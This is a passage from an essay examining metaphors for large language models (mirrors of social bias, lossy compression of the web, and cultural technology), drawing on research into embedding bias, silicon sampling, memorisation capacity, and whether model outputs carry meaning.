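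The match was much weaker for ethnic groups. Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent each group, and found that the share of workers accounted for 28% of the variation for Hispanic Americans and under 7% for Asian Americans. They couldn't apply the method to Black Americans, because too many share surnames with white Americans. The weaker results may be partly due to using surnames as a measure, but they leave the evidence for an accurate reflection mostly limited to men and women.

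Even for occupations, the vectors seem to reflect what people think of a job more than who does it. In the historical vectors, occupations with equal numbers of men and women still lay closer to the words for men. In the preprint of the study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) also compared the Google News vectors with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' gender associations, and the actual shares of men and women in each occupation alone accounted for 41%. When the researchers entered both into one analysis, only the ratings remained significant. The raters may not represent Americans in general, however.

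Writing is also an imperfect record of what people think. In a comment under Narayanan's post, Harald Korneliussen observed that a rant against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in the vectors, because the words would appear together once more. A modern language model can do better because it takes account of whole sentences. But people write more about what surprises or annoys them than about what they take for granted, and no method of training can recover what they left out. The proportions in the data are unknown, as with GPT-2's nurse, because neither study counted the sentences behind an association.

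### Survey respondents made of text

Social scientists have tried to use the reflection to study human groups. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contains many biases rather than one, and that a researcher can elicit a particular group's attitudes by giving the model a first-person backstory, such as that of a retired farmer in Iowa who votes Republican. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the model's answers match those of the real group. In their method, silicon sampling, researchers give the model backstories for a whole population and collect its answers as if they were survey responses.

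The method can correct one of the faults that Vallor describes. The overall share of people who give an answer depends on the size of each group $g$ and on how common the answer is within it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{answer}\mid g)$$

Suppose that men wrote 80% of the training text, and that 40% of the men and 70% of the women in it favour some policy. Support in the text is then 46%. A researcher who prompts the model with equal numbers of male and female backstories gets 55%, which is right for a population that is half female. But this corrects only the group sizes. If the women who wrote online think differently from the women who didn't, the 70% figure is wrong for women as a whole, and adding more backstories won't correct it.

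Argyle and colleagues reported compelling evidence of fidelity for the United States, where GPT-3 reproduced patterns of attitudes from real surveys such as the American National Election Studies. Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a favourable study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, which compared a language model's reactions to 57 ideas for personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. The model's ranking of the ideas reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability, which measures how consistently people answer when asked again. The same paper reports a harder test on the European Social Survey. When the prompt didn't name a country, simulated national averages had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Naming the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but results varied widely between questions. The paper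 also cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found fidelity while others found distorted portrayals of groups and errors across cultures.

More recent models have not removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow way of building such samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and found that the samples from both differed meaningfully from the human respondents. Researchers also have many settings to choose. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scale is presented. A model seems to reflect differences between groups, at least roughly. But a researcher can't know how well it does so on a new question without asking some real people, which uses up part of the saving.

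### Who makes the mirror

Calling a model a mirror can hide the choices its developers make. A mirror reflects whatever is in front of it, but developers select and weight the training data and then post-train the model. If a chatbot "only reflects us", society seems to be at fault for an ugly answer, rather than the company that picked the data and sold the product.

Vallor has an answer to this, because she never claims that the mirror is free of distortion. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that no mirror is neutral, since its makers choose the glass and the coating, and that developers likewise choose what a model magnifies, minimises or excludes. In her lecture she showed pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion had made for the prompt "CEO", none of which showed a woman, and called such output a funhouse image of history. She also insists that institutions choose to repeat the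 past with these tools. They could use the same methods to flag applications that someone is about to reject for a bad reason.

One of Vallor's cases shows how society and a system's developers can share the blame. American hospitals used a program to find the patients who most needed care, and it ranked white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. Its developers had used expected spending as a stand-in for need, although American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Society was responsible for the unequal spending, but the developers chose to treat spending as need, and Vallor says they changed this after the fault was discovered.

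Narayanan concludes that designers should control how, or whether, a system acts on what it has learned, even though he calls it inevitable that a system trained on language will absorb prejudice. A company may be unable to stop a model from learning that most nurses are women, but it can stop the model from turning down a man who applies for a nursing job. The objection about responsibility is therefore a good one against careless uses of the metaphor but a weak one against Vallor's. She leaves open who must do what, however, and Smith and Bakiner remark that her book offers little guidance on governance.

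Her answer also makes the metaphor less informative, because if a mirror can have any coating, calling a model a mirror no longer helps predict what it will do. Google once fine-tuned an image generator to counteract stereotypes, and it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Vallor counts this among the mirror's distortions, but the pictures showed the effect of a decision at Google and resembled neither the past nor the records of it. The metaphor works quite well for base models and for programs that predict past decisions. It fits a chatbot less well the more its developers have trained it to depart from the behaviour recorded in its data.

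### Mirrors and parrots

The mirror metaphor is a claim about the content and values in a model's output, while the parrot metaphor is a claim about whether that output means anything. Either could be true without the other. A system that understood its training text could still absorb the prejudices in it, as people often do from what they read. A system trained only on carefully balanced text would repeat little that people found objectionable, even if it understood none of it.

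Vallor accepts both claims. In 2024 she pointed to language models that gave long, nonsensical instructions for taking one goat across a river, apparently because they followed the well-known puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. She concluded that such systems only ever reflect common patterns. This supports the strong parrot claim but is irrelevant to whether a hiring program repeats a company's past.

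Caliskan and colleagues agree that these systems mirror past human behaviour, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about meaning. They take their results as support for an old idea in linguistics, that the contexts in which people use a word capture much of what it means. Narayanan summarises this in his post as "bias is meaning". On that view, a program can't learn what English speakers mean by "nurse" without also learning that they expect a nurse to be a woman. Hal Daumé replied in a comment under the post that gender certainly correlates with the word but isn't part of its meaning.

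## Lossy compression: a blurred copy of the data

A trained model keeps something of its data in its weights, even after its developers have deleted the text. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), argues that the model keeps a compressed copy. JPEG, a common format for photographs, uses lossy compression, which makes files smaller by discarding detail, so the restored picture only approximates the original. With lossless compression, as in a zip file, a program can restore the original exactly.

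### The photocopier

Chiang begins with a fault that workers at a German construction company noticed in 2013. They had copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy showed 14.13 for all three. The Xerox machine scanned each page and compressed the scan before printing it. To save space, it stored only one of any group of similar patches and printed that one in place of the others. The three labels were similar enough that it stored only one. The workers would have seen that something was wrong if the figures had been blurred, but they were legible.

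Chiang then imagines someone about to lose internet access for good, who has a server with room for 1% of the text on the web. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that far, so she writes a program that stores statistical regularities and discards the exact words. She can no longer search for a quotation, so she adds an interface that answers questions with the gist of what is on the server. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this system.

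The comparison offers an explanation for hallucinations. A program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it will fill the gaps with what usually goes there, much as an image program estimates a lost pixel from its neighbours. Like the wrong room sizes, the result looks plausible until someone checks it against the original.

The comparison with lossy compression also suggests why people credit ChatGPT with understanding. A chatbot that answered every question with an exact quotation would seem little better than a search engine. ChatGPT rephrases, like a student putting ideas in her own words, which teachers rightly take as a sign of learning. Chiang argues that a lossy copy has to rephrase because it no longer contains the exact words. This is a good reason not to treat paraphrase as proof of understanding. It doesn't show that ChatGPT lacks understanding, since a student who has forgotten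 the exact words of a textbook may still know the subject.

### Coding a phrase by hand

Language models and compression are also linked mathematically. Any language model can serve as the main part of a lossless compression program, using arithmetic coding. The sender and receiver need identical copies of the model. Each possible text gets an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the probability the model assigns to that text, and the sender transmits a short binary number that identifies the interval.

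Suppose the text so far is "The" and the sender wants to transmit "food was bland". The model gives "food" a probability of 0.5, so "food" gets the first half of the line. It then gives "was" a probability of 0.8, so "food was" gets the first 80% of that half. The three possible endings, "delicious" (0.5), "expensive" (0.3) and "bland" (0.2), divide the "food was" segment in that order.

| Token | Probability | Stretch of the line | Cost in bits |
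|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| was | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.32 |
| bland | 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.4 | 2.32 |

The final stretch is 0.08 long, which is the product of the three probabilities. The sender needs a binary fraction that stays in this stretch whatever digits follow. The shortest is 0.01011, which covers the numbers from 0.34375 to 0.375, so the message is 01011. The receiver, who has the same model, sees that this number lies in the stretch for "food", then in the one for "was", then in the one for "bland". The more predictable "food was delicious" has a stretch from 0 to 0.2 and needs only the three digits 000.

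A token to which the model gives probability $p$ therefore takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The tokens here take 3.64 bits in total, and the message took 5 because it must be a whole number of digits. This rounding adds less than two bits to a message of any length, so it hardly matters for a long text. The average number of bits per token is the cross-entropy loss that pretraining reduces. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a model with a lower loss on some text can encode that text losslessly in fewer bits. Developers who improve a model's predictions therefore also make it a better compressor.

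### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) put this into practice by compressing a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech, using both language models and ordinary compression programs. One of the language models was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. For comparison, they also trained a small model on only the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of original size.

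| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla compressed pictures to a smaller size than PNG did, and sound to a smaller size than FLAC did. The paper's abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4% and 16.4% of the originals, which are lower than the figures in its detailed results. The small model more than doubled the size of pictures and speech, because its predictions were fitted to Wikipedia text.

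The last row includes the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode the message. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data it compresses. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models of this kind would have to compress terabytes of data, or more, before the space saved exceeded their own size. The small model still does well with its size included, at 17.7% for Wikipedia.

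Another way of counting, called prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training program. The sender encodes each piece of text with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it. The receiver ends up with the same trained model after receiving only the program and the encoded text. The total size is the size of the program plus the model's loss on each piece before training on it. Large models do much better by this count, but both parties have to do all the training.

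All of this compression is lossless, while Chiang's copy is lossy. In lossless compression, the code records how a text differs from the model's predictions, so a receiver with both the model and the code can recover every word. A chatbot has the model without the code, so it can only produce the kind of text the model predicts.

Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords that broke off in a sentence about hereditary peers who also hold a life peerage. According to the article, such a peer remains a member without needing an election. In one sample, Chinchilla wrote that the peer may use either title but that the hereditary one ranks higher, and in another that the peer may choose to sit as a life peer. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it may well have trained on some version of the article. The continuations read like an encyclopedia but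 don't reproduce what the article says, which is the kind of error that Chiang's photocopier made.

### Memorisation and generalisation in bits

Measuring information in bits also makes it possible to separate what a model has stored about particular texts from what it has learned about language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, do this with a second model, the reference, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. Suppose a sentence from the training data costs 200 bits for a program that knows nothing about language, 40 bits for the reference and 25 bits for the model under study. The model knows 175 bits about the sentence. General knowledge accounts for 160 of them, and the other 15 count as memorised. For a text $x$, in symbols,

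$$m(x) = \log_2 \max\{p_\theta(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference. If the reference predicts the text at least as well, the model has memorised nothing about it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the value of $2^{100}$. A model that answers correctly may have memorised the 31 digits, or it may be able to multiply, and only the first should count as memorisation.

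How much the method counts as memorised depends on the choice of reference. For ordinary text, the reference was a larger model, or a model trained on more data, and that data included the texts in question. If the reference had stored something about those texts, the method would undercount memorisation.

Random strings avoid this difficulty, because there is nothing general to learn about them. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. A model can encode a string in fewer bits only if it has memorised some of it. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount a model stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to its number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight.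 One model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

Each weight occupied 16 bits of memory, so the models used less than a quarter of the space for storage in this sense. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the weights that would store the most. The study separately trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights to check a formula for how well an outsider can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. The formula implies that for current models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per weight, this loss-based test does no better than guessing on an average text.

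### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Models trained on very little data memorised it well enough to complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With more data, the amount of memorised information rose to the model's capacity and then began to fall. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the data approached the capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store texts one by one has to store what the texts have in common. With the largest data sets, the models still completed some training sequences exactly, but they completed unseen sequences at almost the same rate, so the training sequences they completed were probably predictable without memorisation.

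Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and tested them on the other half. Some models had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers, yet learned to solve the test problems without delay. Larger ones often memorised first and only later learned to solve new problems, a pattern called grokking. Song and Ye attribute the difference to larger models memorising faster, since training tends to reach whichever solution takes less time. The experiment shows that spare capacity doesn't prevent generalisation, but not how often models with spare capacity generalise on language, because web text has no single compact rule as division does.

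They also measured capacity by the same general method and got about 0.785 bits per weight. Their models were tiny and learned random answers to short questions instead of whole strings, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but the figure of 3.6 evidently doesn't apply to every model and training task.

### How much a large model could hold

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it stored 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be

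$$8\times10^{9}\times 3.6 = 28.8\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

This is about 0.002 bits per token when divided among 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is an extrapolation, since the model has 400 times as many weights as the largest one in the experiments on random strings. Song and Ye's figure would give about 0.0004 bits per token.

The paper puts the training text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the capacity. Even that estimate may be too low, because it works out to less than half a byte per token, and an English token averages about four letters. By comparison, Chiang's imaginary server had to shrink the web only a hundredfold.

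Chinchilla's compression rate of 8.3% on Wikipedia is equivalent to between two and three bits per token, so 0.002 bits is less than a thousandth of what a very good predictor needs to recover the text. On any of these estimates, the model can't contain its training data as a whole.

But a model can reproduce a lot of text exactly even if the average is small, because it need not spread its capacity evenly. At Chinchilla's compression rate, a half-megabyte novel takes up about 40 kilobytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold more than 80,000 such novels. A real model has far less room for them because its weights also hold grammar and everything else it has learned, but that still leaves plenty of space for texts that occur many times in the data. Chiang's claim that a user looking for an exact sequence will only ever get an approximation is too strong, because researchers have extracted some books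 almost whole. Whether a model that holds a book this way is legally a copy is a separate question.

### Whether good compression requires understanding

Chiang intends the comparison to deflate claims about artificial intelligence, but others find the same mathematics encouraging. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, has offered a prize since 2006 for the best lossless compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and by the time of Chiang's essay the record was 115 megabytes. Hutter expects better text compression to help produce human-level artificial intelligence, because the best compression would come from understanding the text. A program that can apply the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many of the words on a page about physics and reconstruct them later. Ilya Sutskever,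 a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it.

The theoretical basis for this is an inequality that Delétang and colleagues explain. Let $q$ be any method of prediction that a computer can run, and $\ell(q)$ the length in bits of the program for it. An ideal compressor, which considers every possible program, can encode a text $x$ in a number of bits $L(x)$ such that

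$$L(x) \le \ell(q) - \log_2 q(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability the method gives to the text. The program's length counts only once, however long the text is. A rule that takes many bits to state will therefore pay for itself if it saves a little each time it applies.

Chiang accepts the point and gives the example of a file containing a million sums, which would probably be best compressed by writing a calculator. Rough numbers for such a file show why both sides can appeal to the same mathematics. Suppose the sums each add two random five-digit numbers, and only the answers need storing. A program that can't add needs about 17 bits to store each answer, or about 2 megabytes for the whole file. A calculator program of a thousand bytes makes storing the answers unnecessary, and takes up less space than 500 of them.

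Suppose a program adds each column correctly but can't tell when to carry. Each of the four possible carries then takes about one bit to encode, so an answer takes about 4 bits. This achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in bits. But if the program answered questions by never carrying, it would be right only about 9% of the time, when the sum needs no carrying.

So a method that mostly gives wrong answers can greatly improve compression, as Chiang would expect, but the remaining quarter of the saving requires the rule for carrying, or something equivalent, as Hutter would expect. The loss measures how many bits a model has saved, but not whether it used a rule, a rough correlation or a memorised list.

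Chiang thought GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had learned only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. He reports that it was nearly always right when adding two-digit numbers but right only about 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, and that its errors suggested it didn't carry. A program that never carried would get about 9% of five-digit sums right, but the closeness of the two figures may be chance, because such a program would also get nearly half of two-digit sums wrong. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and later models are much better at arithmetic, so the example is weak evidence about current systems.

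*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* is optimistic, as its title indicates, and treats compression as a measure of ability. A close relation between the two would support Hutter's expectation that progress in one brings progress in the other, but it wouldn't settle what understanding is. A calculator contains the rules of arithmetic, but hardly anyone thinks it understands them. Hutter's argument is strongest as a claim that very good compression requires the right rules, which is compatible with Bender's view that a model means nothing by its output.

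### A copy without an original

A JPEG file has one original, and anybody who has both can point to the differences. The same comparison works for some of a chatbot's answers. If it misstates the area of a room in a plan it was trained on, the error can be found by checking the plan. But a chatbot also answers questions that nobody has asked before. Chiang's own example is a description of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, which he explains as interpolation between two points in a space of texts. When an image program interpolates, it estimates a pixel that the original had. No original text about the sock exists, so the answer can't be a blurred copy of one, even if every part of it came from the data.

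A further problem for the comparison is that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed photographs and recorded speech better than programs designed for them. It did so by picking up the patterns in each sample as it went along. A JPEG of a cathedral is no help in compressing a recording of speech. In this respect a model is more like the JPEG format than a JPEG file. The format is based on general knowledge about pictures, such as which details people are unlikely to notice are missing, and it works on pictures its designers never saw. But a model also contains particular items, as a file does. Dividing its information into memorised and general parts measures how much of each there is, and in the experiments on web text the general part became the larger one as the data outgrew the model.

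Chiang proposed a test of the analogy with lossy compression. Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades it, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of the training data for its next model. If models ever produced text good enough to train new ones, he wrote, the analogy would no longer apply. Developers now regularly train models on text written by other models, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. By Chiang's test, this counts against the analogy, but only partly, because developers usually discard the solutions that fail a check. The check adds information that the first model's output didn't contain, whereas resaving a JPEG adds none.

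In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Matthew Kelly tries to keep the idea of compression but drop the idea of a copy. He proposes that models perform "representational compression", compressing the concepts and relations that language expresses and not just the text. On this view, a model reconstructs its outputs from a compressed structure instead of retrieving them from a store. This accounts for new answers better than the JPEG analogy does, but it assumes that models contain such a structure, which neither a low loss nor a good compression rate can show.

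### Statements without their sources

Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, uses compression to explain why a chatbot's statements are hard to trust even when they are true. He distinguishes statistical structure, the patterns that recur across many texts, from what he calls indexical structure, the link between a particular statement and the evidence it came from. Compression keeps the recurring patterns but loses these links, because each link belongs to a single occasion.

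Kelly's example is the phrase "Smith (2019) shows that". A model is trained on thousands of citations and learns where they go, what sort of claim they follow and how they look. A scholar who writes the phrase has normally read Smith and can go back to the page, whereas a model produces it as a likely continuation, without any process leading from Smith's evidence to the claim. A JPEG also loses information about its origins, such as who took the picture and when, but Kelly points out that it doesn't produce sentences presented as reports of what the original showed.

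He concludes that larger models will write more accurate and more convincing citations without restoring the link, a limit he calls the Grounding Ceiling. The limit concerns how a model arrives at its statements, so it can apply to accurate models as much as to inaccurate ones.

Kelly goes too far in writing that what doesn't recur in the training data is not preserved. The models that Morris and colleagues studied stored random strings with no pattern in common, provided that training repeated them often enough. A model can also learn what a particular paper found if many later papers repeat it, so the connection between "Smith (2019)" and Smith's result may be a recurring pattern. Kelly can reply that the model still has no way of going back to Smith. That is true, but it is also true of much human knowledge. Most people who know the boiling point of water couldn't say where they learned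 it, though they don't usually supply a reference for it, as a model may.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to every product built around a model. If a search tool fetches Smith's paper and the model answers from it, a reader can follow the link. Kelly accepts this but replies that the link comes from the search tool, which is outside the compressed model. So when a chatbot produces a reference from its weights alone, his argument gives users a reason to treat it as a suggestion of where to look, and to open the source before relying on it.

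## Cultural technology: a new way to reach what people have written

Chiang's comparison is about what a model contains, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik starts from how people use it, which is mostly to get at what other people have written, drawn or worked out. She regards large models as a cultural technology, like writing, print, libraries and internet search. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person. By this definition print is a cultural technology but steam power is not, although it also changed societies.

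Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that the debate over whether models are intelligent agents rests on a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, the writers of millions of other letters, and the workers who rated the model's answers, though the chat window presents them all as a single character.

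To Shalizi, worrying that models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as worrying that a library card catalogue will. Unlike a catalogue, though, a model can write a job application. Shalizi explains that it does this by treating different-looking contexts as similar and using what followed one of them in the data to continue another. This lets it respond sensibly to requests that nobody has made before. It also makes the model lossy, because it discards whatever distinguishes the contexts it treats as similar.

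### Summaries that leave things out

Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets, bureaucracies and elections, which they call social technologies, because these rework information and libraries don't. If frost destroys a coffee harvest, a café owner on another continent needs to know only that beans cost more. The price sums up the weather, the stocks and the plans of thousands of strangers. Similarly, a bureaucracy reduces households to categories on a form, and an election reduces millions of opinions to a result. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, on the advantage of markets, which is that they leave decisions to people who can make them with the information they have locally.

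A frost can raise the price of coffee, but nobody can infer the frost from the price alone. Farrell and colleagues consider this loss of information a general feature of such summaries. Leaving out so much detail makes them useful, but sometimes also harmful. For example, market prices may not include the damage from carbon emissions. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were building.

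What a summary leaves out can also make some people richer at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where a system of grades let buyers purchase grain without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into the bad to get the whole lot a more lucrative grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how a technical-looking scheme was cheating them. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with language models, because it is very hard to find out what a model leaves out.

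Fitting a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in unusual cases. For example, when a government agency asks for public comments on a proposed rule, a language model can sort thousands of them into themes, but it is poor at noticing the one comment that raises a problem no official had thought of. Finding such problems is much of the reason agencies ask for comments.

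### Passing on and finding out

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish passing on what others know from finding out something new. People can faithfully pass on a belief or skill whether or not it is any good. Children who watch a demonstration, for example, will often copy every step, including the ones that achieve nothing. Finding out something new requires observing the world, acting on it and revising beliefs that the results contradict. Yiu and colleagues argue that no part of a language model's training is designed to do this. A culture needs both imitation and discovery, since imitation spares people from rediscovering everything but is pointless unless somebody discovers things.

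Shalizi borrows a similar distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who contrasted live intelligence with intellect, its stored and shared form. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it. In Shalizi's view, large models give people access to stored intellect, including nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, but not to creative intelligence.

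Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce new things. For example, the editors of a Wikipedia entry may together write something that none of them would have written alone, and someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues class such cases as interpolation, meaning generalisation within what people already know, and reserve "innovation" for inferences that go well beyond it. This boundary is blurred, because a ladder taller than any seen before is, strictly, also outside the known cases.

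### Drawing a circle without a compass

To test the distinction, Yiu and colleagues set problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but only the teapot works, because you can trace around its base. In the imitation part of the test, they asked which object went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

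The researchers tested 30 adults and 42 children aged three to seven, showing the children animations of the problems. They gave five language models the same problems as text, with the options in all six possible orders because the order sometimes changed the answer.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
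| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Choosing at random would give 33%. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 did far worse than that on the problems, presumably because it kept choosing the ruler, as a system that relied on association would. GPT-4 scored clearly below the adults. It also scored nine points below the children, but that gap is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. In the preprint *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which had no results for GPT-4, Yiu and colleagues described the models as "much less capable" than children and adults at this task. They dropped the "much" in the version published five months later. All these models are now several generations old,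 and GPT-4's score gives little reason to expect that the gap has lasted.

Another experiment used a "blicket detector", an imaginary machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it, either alone or in combination. Because the machine and the word are both invented, common knowledge doesn't help. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to models including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, which failed to infer it. Some of the models cited the researchers' earlier articles about blickets, so the test was not entirely new to them. Two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting, also did badly, even after training on every possible rule, so the language models must have lacked more than the ability to act.

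Yiu and colleagues say they use models to find out which abilities a learner can get from text, not to expose the models' failings. By that reasoning, GPT-4's score suggests that much of the skill of choosing teapots can be learned from text, not that GPT-4 innovates. This is a sensible way to study children, but it makes it hard to refute the claim that models only transmit what people have written, because any success can be reclassified as imitation. A fairer test would use a problem that nobody had solved, so recent mathematical results from models are more relevant than the teapot results.

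### Libraries or librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine a stricter version of Gopnik's view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions, which makes them more like libraries than librarians. If so, any meaning in their output must be derivative, coming from the people who wrote the training data. Similarly, a photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means what the original means, even if the copy was made by accident.

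Models also write sentences that no person has written. Lederman and Mahowald use some very simple programs to defend bibliotechnism on this point. One picks words at random from human text. If it ever produced the sentence about Shakespeare, it would do so by chance, like wind blowing sand into the shape of letters, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Another takes a real sentence and swaps the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". Although false, this sentence is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

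They think language models resemble the program that swaps names. The words come from human text, and the output is intelligible only if that text is, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit its meaning without being a copy. This gives some support to the idea that the words in a chatbot's output keep their ordinary English meanings even if the chatbot means nothing by them.

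Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give some facts. It described a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody there had used it for him. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

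Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference:

- The raters who guide post-training might supply it, but models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The developers might, much as the makers of a thermometer give meaning to a reading that nobody anticipated. But then if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model as a component for scoring sentences, only the chatbot's text would have meaning.
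- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random generator could produce the same request by chance, and they judge that the name in the answer would still refer.
- The readers are the most promising candidates, but this makes meaning too cheap. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, yet it wouldn't be speaking English.

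It would be simpler to suppose that the model has intentions of its own. Philosophers called interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well, by predicting it accurately in many situations without much work. By this test, a person can desire coffee but an apple can't desire to fall. The theory doesn't require the system to be conscious. In a preprint from January 2024, Lederman and Mahowald suggested that invented names are evidence that models have such states. In the published paper, they say only that interpretationists may hold this.

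The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks, because the description fits Saint-Just about as well. He sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If only the text determines who Marion Starlight is, there may be no answer, and to say that the model meant Robespierre assumes what the example is supposed to show. The picture is a better example because the named part is on the screen. A bibliotechnist could still reply that people often name new things in writing ("call this point P"), and that a model learns this practice as it learns grammar. But this reply requires accepting that a cultural technology can produce new reference as well as pass on existing reference.

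### Missing authors

A library returns a document with an author and a date, whereas a model blends many documents, usually without naming them. The research-writing blog Inframethodology describes how a reader can track down a badly copied reference in a database by guessing that the date or title is wrong. This doesn't work for a reference that a model has made up, because the document doesn't exist.

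Farrell and Shalizi reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the connections still exist. Researchers with access to the model and its training data can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors. They do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected the output. But few users have such access, and a text that affected the output isn't necessarily a source for the claims in it.

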